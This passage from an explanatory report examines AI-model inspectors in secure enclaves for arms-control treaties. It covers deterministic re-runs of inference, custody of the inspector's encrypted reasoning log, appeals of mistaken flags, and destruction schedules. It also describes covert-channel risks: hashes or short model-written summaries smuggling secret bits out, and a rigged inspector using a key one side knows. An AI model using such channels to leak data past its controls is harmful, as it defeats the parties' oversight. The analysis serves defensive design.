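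Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, matched the numbers that Qwen3 4B produced on A100, L40S and H100 chips, including an H100 in the confidential mode that enclaves use. The exception was a 100-token text on the H100, where 38% of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine. The same could happen in the running example when the inspector, having already loaded the files, reads a short text such as a 50-word question. A re-run on a real H100 should avoid the problem, because that routine gives the same result every time. It would also be faster, since Cankaya's estimates of speed and overhead imply that one large server processor running the emulator would need at least two and a half hours just to read the host's files.

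Later experiments suggest that five facts are not always enough. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B the same prompt several times on an H100, with nothing else in the batch and the model always picking the most likely token. With the default attention routine, repeated runs produced two or three different texts. At the 280th token, one candidate's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two candidates, and the texts diverged from there. When they switched that routine off, all the runs were identical.

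Changing the other requests in a batch also altered the model's choice of tool in two out of 188 cases. In an inspection, the same effect could make the inspector open a different file. Giving the inspector its own GPU removes this cause of variation, because the batch size is then always one.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. With vLLM's ordinary settings and Llama 3.1 8B, only 49 of 90 comparisons matched when the software read the prompt in pieces of different sizes, and 3 of 14 matched when it reused a stored attention cache. Both programs have special modes for reproducible output. Three of the four versions tested matched every time on Llama, but all four had mismatches on Gemma 3 4B. Their own program, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It is slower than the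 ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, but speed matters little for an inspection.

The parties should therefore either use a program like Vosti or also record how the software split the text and when it reused the cache. Before the first session, they should run an invented repository through the inspector many times and reject any routine whose results vary.

The host's replies also have to be the same when the session is repeated. The inspector sends searches to the host's software, and if the host has rebuilt its search index since the session, the same search may return different passages and change what the inspector does next. The host should keep the original replies and supply them again. The running hash shows whether they are the originals.

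A matching verdict is weak evidence that the re-run was exact, because the verdict can only be one of four words. Cankaya suggests hashing the model's internal numbers at the last layer and last token, which depend on the whole calculation before them. If that hash matches, the parties know that the inspector read the same text and reasoned in the same way. But this hash has to leave the room in the original session and, like the hash of a flagged file, could hide 256 bits of a secret, so it should leave only if the clusters agree on it.

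A hash mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone recorded the settings wrongly, a part failed, or one side tampered with something. Cankaya warns against treating every anomaly as cheating, and cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He wants tests beforehand to show which false alarms are common.

### Who should hold the inspector's reasoning

A host that thinks the inspector misread its files will want to see the inspector's reasoning, because an exact re-run will repeat any mistake. In Rowstron's prototype, the reasoning is in the encrypted log, and each side gets a copy. The inspecting party can't open its copy unless the host hands over its private key.

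The inspecting party's copy doesn't count as erased, because the host still has the key, which someone could steal years later. A large enough quantum computer would also break most public-key encryption in use today, and a state can store the log until it has one. NIST published its first standards for encryption meant to resist such computers in August 2024, but nobody can promise that a cipher will hold for decades.

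The encrypted copy is also of little use to the inspecting party, which can't read it if the host refuses to decrypt it. A hash of the log would show equally well whether the version the host produces is the original. The copy helps only if the host has lost its own log but still has the key.

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Host holds the log, inspecting party holds an encrypted copy | The log survives if the host loses its own | A stolen key or a broken cipher exposes the host's files |
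| The same, but the inspecting party deletes its copy by a deadline | Less time for theft | Nobody can check the deletion |
| Host holds the log, inspecting party holds its hash | No copy of the log leaves the host's site | The host can study how the inspector works |
| Log locked with a secret from each side | Neither side can read it alone | Either side can make it unreadable during a dispute |
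| Nobody holds the log, and the parties recreate it by re-running | Nothing to steal | Useless if the re-run isn't exact |

If the parties use Rowstron's arrangement, the host should make a new key pair for each session. It should open the log before passing on the copy, in case a rigged inspector used a key that the inspecting party knows. When the dispute period ends, the host should destroy its private key.

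Locking the log with two secrets protects both sides better. Each side sends the inspector a random string as long as the longest permitted log. The inspector pads the log to that length and combines it with both strings bit by bit, the way the two sides combined their random numbers for the gateway. The result looks random to anyone who doesn't have both strings, however powerful their computer, so both sides can keep a copy. Once the host destroys its string, the inspecting party's copy is permanently unreadable, and the host doesn't need proof of anything the inspecting party has done. The inspecting party can protect its methods by destroying its own string.

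This works only if the parties properly erased the room's machines, which held both strings. The treaty should also count a missing string against the side that lost it. Otherwise, a side that expected to lose a dispute would destroy its string.

### Appeals

The prototype with signed plans, described earlier, has a procedure for mistaken flags. The developers reason that if a flag is wrong, there must be some fact that would show it. The flagged party gets a limited time to provide that fact, and the enclave judges it under instructions that both sides have signed.

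The party can appeal either by making a small correction to its data, such as fixing a typo, and showing that the flag disappears, or by proposing another question whose answer explains the flag. In the running example, the inspector might answer "false" when asked whether a log exists for a test, because the host filed the log under the test's old name. The host could then ask the inspector to confirm that the two names refer to the same test.

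The host in a sealed inspection has committed to its files, so it should submit a corrected file as an additional one. A short ordinary program should then confirm that the corrected file differs from the original only in the agreed lines.

A dishonest host could keep appealing until some change happened to fool the inspector. The developers therefore record every appeal in a public list that nobody can edit, so a long run of rejected attempts is visible. For each successful appeal, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five tokens of free text can carry about 85 bits, more than all 40 answers in the running example, so in a sealed inspection the model should choose the reason from a short fixed list. The parties should also cap the number of appeals, perhaps at three per session.

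The developers think this procedure can resolve almost any dispute, and that it lets them make the inspector more suspicious, since honest parties can clear themselves. That may be too optimistic. An honest host that has lost the relevant log can't clear itself. A false accusation against a state may also do damage before the appeal is over, so the parties should keep a "false" answer confidential until then. The procedure doesn't help an inspecting party that doubts a "true" answer. That party has to ask a new question, which uses more of the leakage budget.

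### Logs that only an enclave can open

The same developers propose a way to store records for longer. Some customers of AI companies demand that the company keep none of their conversations, but a company that keeps nothing can't spot misuse spread over many requests. In the proposal, the enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the result. To check the conversations later, the company sends them to the enclave with a question, and the enclave answers only if the question fits the rules the customer signed. The developers point out that this no longer counts as keeping nothing, because the conversations still exist and poor security could expose them.

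The parties to an inspection could store the inspector's log this way and open it only for an appeal. But the hardware ties the private key to one chip and one version of the software, so they may lose the log if the chip fails or they fix a fault in the software. They also can't destroy the server until the time for appeals has passed, which gives attackers months instead of hours to try the attacks on enclaves described earlier. Two companies might accept these risks, but rival states are better off with a log locked by two secrets, which doesn't depend on any chip staying secure after the session.

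### What to keep after the example session

The schedule below assumes that either side may contest an answer for 90 days. If a dispute is still open then, the items are kept until it ends. The log is a backup in case the inspection can't be re-run exactly, which nobody appears to have done for a whole inspection with a model of this size.

| Item | Holder | Period | How the parties destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
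| Context, attention cache and anything else in memory | Nobody | End of session | Overwriting, then an hour without power |
| Servers, including their firmware chips | Locked room | Until they leave the room | Melting or burning the chips with both sides watching |
| The exact files (400 KB) and the host's replies to the inspector | Host | 90 days | Host decides, since the data is its own |
| The 40 questions (12 KB) | Inspecting party | 90 days | Inspecting party decides |
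| Locked log | Both | 90 days | Each side destroys its own random string |
| Model, software, settings and random seed | Both | 90 days | No special method, since none of it is secret |
| Signed answers, file hashes and final running hash | Both | Permanently | None |
| Running total of bits revealed | All treaty members | Until the host has replaced every secret it covers | None |

If the inspection happens every year, the host should reuse the random data it added to each file, so that unchanged files keep the same hash. After the last inspection, it can destroy the random data, and then nobody can test guesses against the old hashes.

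Both sides sign a certificate when they leave the room and another after the 90 days. The certificates build on NIST's form for destroyed equipment, with its serial numbers, methods and names, and add the following:

- the final running hash, which identifies the session;
- the times when the power went off and came back on, and the temperature of the memory;
- the number of faults and restarts, and the bits they used up;
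- every item that still exists, with its holder and the date for its destruction;
- every item destroyed, marked "seen by both sides" or "declared by one".

The last distinction matters because both sides can watch a chip burn, but the inspecting party can only declare that it deleted its questions, and the host can only declare that it destroyed its string. If a copy turns up later, the certificate will show who made the false declaration. Each side keeps a signed original, and the treaty's secretariat keeps a third.
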